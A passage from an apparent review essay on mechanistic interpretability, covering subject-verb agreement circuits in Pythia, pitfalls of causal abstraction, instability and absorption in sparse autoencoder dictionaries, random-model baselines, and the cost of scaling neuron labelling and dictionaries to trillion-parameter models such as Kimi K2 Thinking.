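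They tested the circuit in two ways, starting from a model that on average makes the right verb about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 3.48. When they fixed the whole circuit at its average activations, the logarithm fell to 0.76, a ratio of about two to one. The necessity of the circuit is the share of the preference that disappears:

(3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

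They then copied the circuit's activations from the sentence with the other number and left the rest of the model alone. The logarithm went from 3.48 to −2.29, so the model now preferred the other verb by about ten to one. A complete reversal would have taken it to −3.48. The sufficiency of the circuit is the share of that distance it covers:

(3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

The researchers built the circuit from a single artificial template, but it was also 73% necessary and 82% sufficient on 80 sentences from Wikipedia. One direction within the head accounted for almost all of the effect, and removing everything else the head carries did not harm agreement. This is much stronger evidence than a probe score, because the researchers can predict which verb the model will choose after they change a tiny part of it.

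The account has gaps, some of which Yao and colleagues point out. They chose parts of the circuit by hand, the circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb, and other parts of the model also carry information about number. More important for grammar, the circuit explains how number gets from the subject to the verb, but not how the head picks out *key* rather than *cabinet*. At the end of training, Pythia-1B's errors were on sentences where the two nouns differ in number, so the second noun may still interfere. A model could do all this without representing a dependency tree.

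The location of the circuit also changes during training. Yao and colleagues followed Pythia-1B and ten Pythia-410M models, each trained from a different random start. All of them learned agreement within the first 2% of training and then stayed fairly accurate, but their circuits kept changing, usually towards fewer neurons. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 contributed most at first, and the head in layer 13 contributed most later. In all eleven models, the set of the three most important heads changed between early training and the end. A map of the circuit in one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next, even if both versions are equally grammatical.

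Semantic roles, or who did what to whom, are harder to follow than agreement. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to these roles, phrasing them as questions such as *Who took a walk?* It trains linear probes on models with fixed parameters and compares them with models trained further on the task. If the gap is small, the roles were mostly recoverable before the extra training. The study also uses targeted ablations to look for the parts of the model that matter. Yao and colleagues also cite work by Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas on circuits for semantic roles and how they emerge in training.

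All of these models are small. Pythia-70M has 70 million parameters, the model containing the 18-neuron circuit has 1 billion, and the largest model Lu and colleagues studied has 14 billion.

### When a match proves too little

Many of these experiments use an approach called causal abstraction. The researcher proposes a simple procedure, such as "find the subject's number, then choose the verb", and matches a part of the model to each step. If changing a part has the same effect as changing its matching step would, the researcher concludes that the model carries out the procedure.

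Researchers often look for the matching part by training a map that rearranges an activation so that one block of numbers stands for one step. The map is usually linear, like a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can take any reversible form, researchers can match essentially any procedure to any network that gives the right answers. The proof also assumes that the network never gives two different inputs the same activation, that activations in every layer can produce every possible answer, and that the network has room for the procedure's steps in the right order.

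They demonstrated the problem with texts such as *Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to*, where the answer is *Juana*. The proposed procedure has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. With a map of eight non-linear layers, interventions on this step had the predicted effect nearly 100% of the time in Pythia models with random parameters. Those models were untrained, so they couldn't have been carrying out the procedure.

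The map itself computed the answer. An untrained network scrambles its input but doesn't lose it, so a powerful enough map can recover the names and their order, calculate the answer, and construct an activation that produces it. Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with large probes. Researchers had hoped to avoid it by intervening on the model, but an intervention through a trained map can reintroduce it.

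A linear map may miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, while an unrestricted map can find a procedure that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to expect linear representations, and say that otherwise researchers face a trade-off with no principled solution. In their experiments, linear maps matched the procedure well only in the trained model, but even there they sometimes did better than the model itself.

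Testing on new data partly addresses this problem. The non-linear map failed when the names in the test texts differed from those in training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it will work on words absent from its training data. The circuit in Pythia-1B is less open to this objection, since identifying its neurons and head requires no trained map and the circuit also works on other kinds of sentence. The single direction within the head does come from a trained map, but that map is linear.

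### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would change the grammatical structure without changing the words or their number. In *The keys to the cabinet*, a structural probe should show that *cabinet* depends on *keys*. A researcher could edit the activations only along the directions the probe uses, until the probe shows *keys* depending on *cabinet* instead. Separate probes would check that *keys* still registered as plural and *cabinet* as singular. If later layers use the structure that the probe reads, the model should now give *is* a higher probability than *are*. If they use only a number signal that some other rule has attached to the right noun, the edit should have no effect.

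Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2021 study that came close to this, in which Tucker and colleagues used syntax probes to edit activations. The edits sometimes changed a model's behaviour as predicted, but the effects weren't consistent across models or probes.

A new attempt would need the safeguards that the studies above lacked or only partly had. The researcher would choose the layer and the strength of the edit in advance, instead of reporting the best result of many. The test sentences would use nouns, verbs and constructions absent from the probe's training data, and several hundred sentences would be much better than 48. Neither random edits of the same size nor the same procedure in an untrained model should produce the same effect.

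If the verbs changed as predicted under those conditions, that would be strong evidence that the model uses the structure the probe recovers. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might store the same tree along other directions or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

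## Whether there is one correct set of units

An edit that changes a model's answer shows that the edited part matters, but not that researchers have divided the model correctly, because several divisions might each support successful edits. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no different set would do as well), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones). A model might have such a set, as matter has chemical elements, or people might be able to divide it in many ways, as they can a landscape.

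### The same data with a different seed

If a dictionary lists the model's own concepts, training a second dictionary on the same activations should give much the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 entries, on one feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their seed, the number that determines a network's random starting weights.

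They then paired the entries one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity of the pairs. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions of length 1, so it is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.) An entry counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of entries met this standard, and 30% did in dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B.

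Some of the unmatched entries were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 when another model used it to identify passages where the entry was active. The entry paired with it in the second dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and a quite different description. Anyone who had trained only the second dictionary would have missed this entry, with no sign that it was missing.

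Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a less gloomy picture. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries on GPT-2 and checked how often each entry had a counterpart in the other 95. On average an entry reappeared in about 75% of them. Their dictionaries were smaller than those of Paulo and Belrose, who had found that larger dictionaries overlap less, and they compared only decoder directions. The overlap also depends a good deal on how the autoencoder enforces sparsity:

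| Design | Active entries per token | Variance explained | Entries found in at most 5% of other runs | Entries found in at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK, which keeps only the strongest entries | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each entry | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

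The last two designs reconstruct the activations equally well, but the TopK dictionary has three times as many entries that almost never reappear. So at least some of the instability comes from the tool. Longer training reduces the instability at first, but in the main TopK setting about 8% of entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable entries also matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable entries and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable entries are active less often. Removing the stable entries still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. Unstable entries tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical constructions and broader meanings.

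The part of a dictionary that recurs across training runs is probably the part that matters most. But recurrence doesn't prove that the units are the model's own. Every run minimises the same loss, so if a wrong division gives a lower loss, all the runs may produce it.

### A concept that takes up a plane

One reason entries don't reappear may be that the model represents some concepts in more than one dimension. Suppose it arranges the days of the week evenly around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), and so on through Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). "Two days later" is then a rotation by 103 degrees from any starting day.

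A sparse autoencoder can describe the circle of days only with single directions. If the dictionary has one entry along each axis, Tuesday needs activations of 0.62 and 0.78, which add 1.40 to the sparsity penalty. A separate entry for Tuesday would add only 1, so if the dictionary has room, training will favour seven entries, one for each day. The labels would all be right, but the list would not show that the days form a circle, and "two days later" would become seven unrelated rules.

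With room for only three entries, one run might place them at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and a researcher might label them "Monday", "midweek" and "start of the weekend". Another run might place them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, for "Tuesday", "Thursday and Friday" and "Sunday". Both runs would have found the same plane, and both sets of entries can describe every day. But each entry's closest counterpart in the other run is 60 degrees away, a similarity of 0.5, so none would count as shared.

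Something like this seems to happen in real dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable entries of one run lie mostly in a lower-dimensional region of activation space than the stable ones, and that this region is largely the same in other runs. They also made artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Dictionaries with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but an entry for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. They conclude only that instability can arise this way.

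Leask and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues, who found a group of entries in a GPT-2 dictionary whose combined reconstructions of the weekday names form a circle. The dictionary preserved the information, but researchers could see the circle only by combining several entries.

### What a larger dictionary adds

Changing the size of a dictionary has more complicated effects than changing the seed. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, all for the same layer of GPT-2, by moving entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones.

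Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the small dictionary has one entry, which rebuilds it as (2, 0), with a squared error of 1. Adding an entry that supplies (0, 1) reduces the error to 0, so the new entry contains information that the small dictionary lacked. If the added entry instead supplies (2, 0) again, the total becomes (4, 0) and the error rises to 5. The error rises because both entries supply the same information, so the new one can only replace the old one.

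In every comparison, the larger dictionary contained both entries for new concepts and narrower versions of old entries. Researchers call the latter feature splitting. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Small dictionaries therefore miss some concepts entirely.

Some entries in the larger dictionaries resembled several entries in a smaller one, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". To test whether such entries could be broken into parts, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one dictionary instead of on activations. It represented each direction with about four of its own 2,304 entries. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that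 start with a capital E.

These breakdowns are informative. Given only the labels of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remaining 45% may include something specific to Einstein. Two directions can also share a component because their concepts are related, as Einstein and "scientist" are, without the model building one out of the other. The result is therefore good evidence that larger dictionaries don't simply get closer to a list of basic units, but weaker evidence that the parts are more basic for the model than the whole.

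### The S entry that misses "short"

Splitting does little harm as long as the pieces are easy to find. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one entry for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L", and a researcher can use both. They also describe a worse problem, feature absorption, in which a general entry does not activate on some of the cases it should cover, because a more specific entry activates instead.

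The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the first number in an activation says that a word starts with S and the second that the word is *short*. *Sun* gives (1, 0) and *short* gives (1, 1). Two dictionaries can rebuild both words exactly:

| Word | Separate entries: "starts with S", "short" | Absorbed: "starts with S", "short" |
|---|---|---|
| *sun* | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| *short* | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

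In the absorbed version, the "short" entry points along (0.71, 0.71), so it also represents the initial S. The penalty for *short* falls from 2 to 1.41 and the number of active entries falls from two to one, with no loss in reconstruction. Training therefore favors the absorbed dictionary, even though its "starts with S" entry does not activate on *short*.

Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They gave it prompts that listed words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. One entry in layer 3 looked like a detector for words that start with S, and it scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that counts both false alarms and misses. But it was inactive on *short*, even though a linear probe could detect the S there and the model could name it. An entry for the word *short* in its various spellings was active instead.

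Ablating the "short" entry sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter. Ablating only the part of the entry's direction that did not lie along the probe's "starts with S" direction had no significant effect, so the entry was supplying the information that the word starts with S.

Chanin and colleagues also tested small artificial data sets whose true features they knew. The autoencoder recovered four independent features perfectly, but absorption occurred when one of them appeared only together with another. This is about the clearest evidence that a sparse autoencoder can fail to find the right units even when they exist and each is a single direction. Absorption appeared in every language-model dictionary they examined, several hundred in all, and was worse in larger and sparser ones. Their measure probably understates absorption because it ignores cases where the general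 entry is only weakened.

The misses are hard for an auditor to foresee. An entry for deception might work on most examples but fail on one kind of lie that has its own entry. Newer designs, such as *Tree SAE* (2026), try to build in the hierarchy. *Tree SAE* uses the same first-letter tests to measure absorption and splitting.

### Readable features in a random model

The entries in a dictionary could also get sensible labels when the model has no concepts to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers, which left them unable to do anything useful with language. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the random models' activations and had Llama 3.1 70B describe a sample of 100 entries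 from each autoencoder.

The same Llama model scored each description by reading passages with certain words marked and judging whether the entry was active on those words. In the larger models, the scores for random and trained versions were surprisingly similar. They fell almost to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

The control suggests an explanation. A random network has learned nothing, but it still turns the same word into similar activations each time. A dictionary can therefore find an entry for *river* in it, and "the word *river*" accurately describes that entry. The structure comes from language itself, because each word is rare and most are absent from any given text.

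This result undermines the use of high average scores for automatic descriptions as evidence. Towards Monosemanticity relied partly on such scores, and so did the comparison of entries with neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. The result doesn't undermine the experiments in which swapping the Texas entries for California ones changed the answer to Sacramento, since a random model has no answer to change. Heap and colleagues don't claim that dictionaries for trained models contain nothing more than those for random ones.

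They also found that the entries of later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in trained models, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models entries responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer. The scores had missed this difference. Earlier studies had found larger gaps between trained and random models. The descriptions did distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and dictionaries extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

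Gerasimov and colleagues gave the most useful reply when they repeated the comparison on GPT-2 with different seeds. The descriptions for the random model again scored well, but few of its dictionary entries reappeared from one run to the next, while many of the trained model's did. Reproducibility therefore detects something the model gained from training, even if it can't show that the dictionary has divided it into the correct units.

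### Mixtures and duplicates among the busiest entries

Another weakness of average scores is that they give a rarely used entry as much weight as one that is always active. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose judging a dictionary as a whole by whether its entries can serve as "atomic interpretable units". They derive five requirements: no two entries stand for the same concept, no concept is missing, no entry mixes concepts, no entry is dead, and few entries are active at once.

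They evaluated more than 600 sparse autoencoders and ranked the entries of each by dominance, an entry's average share of the total activation. These shares are very uneven. In a typical dictionary of thousands of entries, the ten most frequently active made up 7.8% of the activation.

In the test for mixtures, a language model described an entry from examples. A judge then used the description to rank three new texts by how active the entry was on each: weakly, moderately or strongly. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The judge was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of entries and 64.1% of the time for the rest.

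Zhang and Wang conclude that the entries that matter most are systematically less likely to have a single meaning. The difference is statistically clear but small. It reached about five points in the TopK designs and was absent from two of the seven designs tested. A low score could also mean that an entry has one meaning that is hard to put into words, which may be true of the broad concepts behind very active entries. The dominant entries also did worse on artificial data, which partly answers this objection because the true concepts are known and no language model acts as judge.

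The evidence for duplicates is stronger. If two entries count as duplicates when their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, the most dominant quarter of entries had 1.64 times as many duplicates per entry as the average. Some duplicates have nearly the same effect but are active in different places, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. For example, one entry in a dictionary for Pythia-160M responds to *the*, and another to possessives such as *whose* and *'s*. They were active 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only seven times together. Adding either direction to the model's activations changed its predictions in much the same way.

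Whether this is a fault depends on how we define a unit. Many linguists put *the* and *whose* in one class, determiners, because they fill the same slot before a noun. By that standard, the dictionary wrongly splits one concept into two. Someone who defines units by when they are active would say that the split is correct. Researchers can't use the framework to choose between these definitions, because they have to choose how finely to divide the concepts before they can measure a dictionary against them.

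### Whether neurons avoid the problem

Neurons have the advantage of being part of the model, so two researchers who study the same model have the same neurons. They don't have to choose a seed or a dictionary size, and there is no sparsity penalty to cause absorption. If a neuron for words that start with S were inactive on *short*, that would be a fact about the model, not an error introduced by a tool.

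However, it applies to the neurons, not to their labels. Wilam draws his prompts from a written recipe, and he measured how much his readings for Python code depend on it. Reweighting the same prompts to a different mix of ingredients shifted the readings by a median of 2.34 times the noise, which he measured as the difference between two independent draws. What a neuron appears to respond to therefore depends partly on which texts the researcher considers ordinary. He also counts the 5% of neurons with the largest readings as carriers of a construct, and another cut-off would give a longer or shorter list. Cammarata's audit similarly depends on whether "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one thing.

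Neurons don't solve the problem of the circle either. A neuron that reads the weekday plane along the Monday direction gets 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative values from Wednesday to Saturday. The positive values would be labeled "around Monday" and the negative values "later in the week". Both labels would be accurate, but neither would show the rotation that takes any day to the next.

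Audits of neurons also need the comparison with a random model, because even a neuron with random weights can respond consistently to particular words. Wilam counts a construct as concentrated in a few neurons only if it is clearly more concentrated than in a model with the same architecture but random weights.

### A result that would favour one set

A set of units can have good labels, reconstruct activations accurately and agree across random seeds even if the model doesn't use those units. A better test would be whether researchers can use the units to predict the effects of edits that they didn't use to find the units.

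The days of the week would make a good test. A researcher could use only Monday to Friday to find a change to the activations that makes the model answer as if the day were two days later, then apply that change to Saturday and Sunday. If the unit is the circle formed by the seven days, the same rotation should work for both new days. A list of seven separate entries gives no such prediction, so success would favour the plane containing the circle over the list, even though the list labels every day correctly.

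The same design could compare neurons with dictionaries. Researchers would fix the units and their labels in advance, use the same number of units from each, and score the predictions on new texts and new edits, with a random-weight model and random directions as controls. If one set clearly predicted better across many tasks, that would be a reason to call its units the model's own. The case would be stronger if methods with different training objectives produced the same units, since those methods would be less likely to share a bias.

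The best set of units might also depend on the task. That would support the advice of Leask and colleagues, who are unsure whether canonical units exist and suggest trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task.

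## Whether the tools work on models with hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters

Most of the evidence on dictionaries, neurons and grammar comes from models with fewer than 40 billion parameters, while the largest open models have more than a trillion. To use the same tools on the largest models, researchers have to store activations, train a dictionary, label its entries or the model's neurons, and trace how these affect each other. The resources needed for each step grow at different rates, so one step can be easily feasible while another is not feasible at all.

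### From 307,200 neurons to 47 million

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and an older relative of Kimi K3, has about a trillion parameters and a mixture-of-experts design. According to its published configuration, the first of its 61 layers has an ordinary feed-forward block of 18,432 neurons. Each of the other 60 has 384 experts to choose from and one that always runs, with 2,048 neurons apiece. The total is

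18,432 + 60 × 385 × 2,048 = 47,327,232 neurons

For any one token, the model runs only eight of the 384 experts in each layer, plus the permanent one.

| | GPT-2 XL | Kimi K2 Thinking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in one slice | 1,600 | 7,168 | 4.5 |
| Neurons that run for each token | 307,200 | 1.1 million | 3.7 |
| Neurons in all | 307,200 | 47.3 million | 154 |
| Working years for one person to label them, at ten minutes each | 28 | 4,400 | 154 |
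| Pairs of neurons | 47 billion | 1,100 trillion | 24,000 |

Storage is the easiest of these problems. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company saved Kimi K2 Thinking's activations at one layer for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia. At two bytes per number, the activations would fill 43 terabytes, and compression reduced this to about 33 terabytes. Saving all 61 layers with the same compression would take around 2,000 terabytes.

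Goodfire modified software that normally serves the model to users. Each slice goes into a temporary store on the graphics processor, and a separate process moves it to disk while the model keeps running. A machine with eight processors handled 14,000 tokens a second, so ten machines need about six hours. At $3 an hour per processor, that would cost roughly $1,400.

However, a mixture-of-experts model needs more text per neuron. If the model used its experts equally often, each would process only one token in 48, or about 62 million of the 3 billion tokens.

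The size of a dictionary depends on the width of a slice and the number of entries, and only indirectly on the number of parameters in the model. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides dictionaries for seven Qwen models. Two of these models, Qwen3-1.7B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, have slices of 2,048 numbers, so a dictionary of about 32,000 entries is the same size for both, although the second model has some 18 times as many parameters. But the larger model probably represents more concepts, and the Qwen Team also trained dictionaries of about 128,000 entries for its mixture-of-experts models to capture finer distinctions.

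Tracing interactions with a cross-layer transcoder takes much more computing power, because each entry needs a separate set of output weights for its own layer and every later one. If researchers spread 10 million entries evenly over Kimi K2 Thinking's 61 layers, an average entry would write to 31 layers, with 7,168 weights for each. The transcoder would have about 2.2 trillion output weights, twice the model's number of parameters. Even 10 million entries might be too few, since Anthropic used that many for a research model with only 18 layers.

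### What the GPT-4 dictionary lost

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, studies how the compute needed to train a dictionary grows with its size. The team trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on one layer of GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of the entries were dead, compared with 65% in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

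Their main result was a set of scaling laws, formulas that predict a dictionary's error from its size, its sparsity and the computation used to train it. The error fell smoothly as dictionaries grew, but the computation needed for training rose faster than the number of entries. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens a dictionary needed grew roughly as the number of entries to the power 0.65. A dictionary with ten times as many entries would therefore need about 4.5 times as many tokens. Each token would also pass through a network ten times as large, so training would take around 45 times as much computation. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

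Gao and colleagues then ran GPT-4 on the rebuilt activations instead of the real ones. Its loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's computation. This comparison avoids the problem that Bushnaq sees in scores based on loss alone. A model trained with a tenth of the computation would still write fluent English and know the capital of France, so the dictionary may have missed much of what made GPT-4 better than such a model. Auditors of a new model most want to understand those improvements.

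The replacement affected only one layer, and errors would probably build up if researchers replaced several. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reported that Anthropic thought finding all the features of Claude 3 Sonnet might take more computing power than training the model did.

### Dictionaries for open models

Google DeepMind has released the broadest set of tools for a single family of open models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes dictionaries and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Most of the dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 entries. Four layers of each model also have residual-stream dictionaries with around a million entries. Google DeepMind (2025) suggests using the tools to study jailbreaks and cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from its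 internal state.

The release is less complete for interactions between layers. McDougall and colleagues built cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest models. Special software kept computation roughly proportional to the number of layers, but the number of weights still grew with the square of the number of layers. For the three larger models, they provide a more limited tool that covers four layers at a time. They also write that the field has no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality, so even full coverage of a 27-billion-parameter model does not show how much of the model the dictionaries explain.

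Dictionaries for much larger models exist, but each covers a small part of the model. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced two for DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, one trained on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. The title of the release page, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, indicates that both are for layer 37. Goodfire also trained a dictionary on saved activations from Kimi K2 Thinking and used it to steer the model's reasoning during generation, which shows that some directions affect the model. Goodfire's account gives no reconstruction error or label scores, so this dictionary can't be compared with OpenAI's.

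Steering worked differently in DeepSeek R1. It failed from the first token of the response and worked only after the model had written a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about", perhaps because the model treated that phrase as part of the prompt. Steering other models too strongly usually makes the text fixate on the concept and then become incoherent. With some entries, R1 first went back to its original behaviour and became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire hasn't studied these effects systematically and suspects that they come from training the model to reason, not from its size. Whatever the cause, an intervention that works on a small chat model may need to be worked out again for a large reasoning model.

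### What is known about Kimi K3

Cammarata makes the claim about the largest models, writing that he found results similar to those for Qwen3-32B in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. If he is right, about nine in ten neuron poles in such a model have one main function. In his summary, he doesn't say how many neurons he sampled from Kimi K3, and he leaves the details to a companion paper. In the companion study published on 10 November, Tigges and colleagues report their main results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. No group outside Goodfire appears to have published a check of the Kimi K3 result.

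Independent support for analyzing neurons comes from much smaller models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), whose subtitle calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise", used models with up to 27 billion parameters. Hindustan Times said it was too early to tell whether Cammarata's approach would scale to the millions of neurons in frontier models.

Testing the claim would not take very much work, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the model. If 90% of poles have one main job, a random sample of 1,000 would give an estimate within about two percentage points, whether the model has 300,000 neurons or 47 million. The sample would have to include experts that the model seldom uses, and the judges would need a fixed standard for what counts as one job. Kimi K3's parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware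 could run the test.

Confirming the average wouldn't show that the whole model is readable. In a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking, the 2–4% of poles that Cammarata doesn't yet understand would number 1.9 to 3.8 million. An auditor looking for a hidden goal couldn't assume that it lies outside those poles.

### Narrower neurons and more connections

In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata argues that size helps because "bigger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognize". One of his examples is a neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. He also compares the work to a crossword, in which each answer limits those around it. If a neuron labelled "ships" strongly drives one labelled "Titanic", each label makes the other more plausible.

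McDougall and colleagues found some evidence of a similar pattern in dictionaries, where entries that were active less often got slightly better interpretability scores. But the scoring model had to tell passages that activate an entry from passages that don't, which is easier when an entry responds only to something unusual.

Narrow neurons are also harder to observe firing. Suppose a neuron in Kimi K2 Thinking fires strongly on one in every 10 million tokens that reach its expert. The expert receives one token in 48, so 3 billion tokens of text would contain about six examples, too few to label the neuron reliably.

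The main counterargument is that the number of interactions inside a model grows faster than researchers can explain them. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow. Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impossible. If researchers ablated every neuron of Kimi K2 Thinking in turn, using 1,000 tokens of text for each, one machine running at Goodfire's rate of 14,000 tokens a second would finish in about 39 days. Ablating every pair of neurons in the same way would take about 2.5 million years.

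But researchers could skip most pairs of neurons, and the number of distinct rules may grow more slowly than the number of connections. If a car neuron splits into ten neurons for types of car, and each connects to the same neuron for wheels, those ten connections express one rule. Cammarata's argument holds only if this is typical of large models. A split can also create new rules, for example if only the neuron for racing cars connects to one for pit stops.

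Researchers could measure which effect is stronger. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers could look for the smallest circuit that meets the same standard in each model of one family, from under a billion parameters to the largest available. If the circuit stayed near 200 neurons, the growing number of possible pairs would matter little for this behaviour. If it grew in proportion to the number of neurons in the model, explanations would become harder to read even if every neuron had a perfect label.

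### What AI agents change

Labelling every neuron in a trillion-parameter model was impossible before language models could write the labels. With AI agents, the main obstacle is cost. If an agent's work on one neuron cost ten cents, labelling every neuron would cost about $31,000 for GPT-2 XL and about $4.7 million for Kimi K2 Thinking, which a large AI company could afford. Agents can also run experiments before they write a description, as they did for Tigges and colleagues.

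The labels are hard to check. If 5% were wrong, Kimi K2 Thinking would have 2.4 million wrong labels. Checking a random 1,000 would give an estimate of the error rate, but wouldn't show which of the remaining labels were wrong. A second agent helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first, and two copies of the same model may both accept a plausible label that is wrong. Errors can also spread, because an agent that sees the labels of neighbouring neurons may choose a new label to match a wrong one.

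Text that differs from the examples used to write a label can provide a better test of it. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether published labels for Gemma 3's dictionary entries still fit when the language, script or wording of a text changes. Its breakdown of the effects of these changes held in models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Such direct comparisons across sizes are rare, but a trillion-parameter model is nearly 40 times larger than the largest of these.

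Labels may also need replacing when a company updates a model. But McDougall and colleagues didn't have to start again for the chat versions of Gemma 3. They trained the original versions' dictionaries a little further, citing earlier evidence that most entries survive the change to a chat version. A model trained from scratch would still need a new dictionary and new labels.

### Grammar stops at 20 billion parameters

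The published results become fewer and less detailed as models get larger, and this is clearest for grammar.

| Result | Largest model of known size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Structural probes for dependency trees (Agarwal and colleagues) | Several models | Up to 8 billion |
| Neurons that control verb agreement (Arora and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion |
| Who leaves in *John promised Mary to leave* (Lu and colleagues) | Qwen3-14B | 14 billion |
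| Binding of words to grammatical roles (Zhang and McCoy) | GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion |
| Dictionaries for every layer (*Qwen-Scope*) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion |
| A dictionary for one layer (Goodfire) | Kimi K2 Thinking | About 1 trillion |

Computing requirements don't explain the gap. A structural probe that keeps 128 dimensions would have fewer than a million parameters on Kimi K2 Thinking. One of Goodfire's machines could process ten thousand 20-word sentences, or 200,000 tokens, in about 14 seconds while saving a single layer's activations. Even if saving all 61 layers were a hundred times slower, the run would take less than half an hour and produce less than 200 gigabytes of data.

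It is unknown whether the largest models represent grammar in the way that BERT and Llama seem to, probably because linguists rarely have a machine with eight large processors, and companies with such machines care more about deception than about dependency links. The largest models might use cleaner syntactic trees, since they handle difficult sentences better. They might also rely more on memorised patterns, since they have more room for them. Causal experiments, such as tracing grammatical number from the subject to the verb, would take longer than probing but would still need only short sentences.

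### What outsiders can check

Few people can run the largest models, so outsiders may be unable to test these tools even when a model's parameters are public. For this reason, when Goodfire released its dictionaries for DeepSeek R1, it included databases of the texts on which each entry was most active. Anyone can use these to judge whether a label fits the strongest examples, but not to find out how often an entry misses its concept or how removing the entry would change the model's answer.

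Outsiders can do even less with closed models. OpenAI published a tool for browsing the entries of its GPT-4 dictionary, but ablating an entry requires GPT-4's weights. Repeating the swap of Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku or the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 would likewise require those models' weights. Outsiders also can't repeat the cost estimate above for these models, because the companies haven't published the number of layers or neurons.

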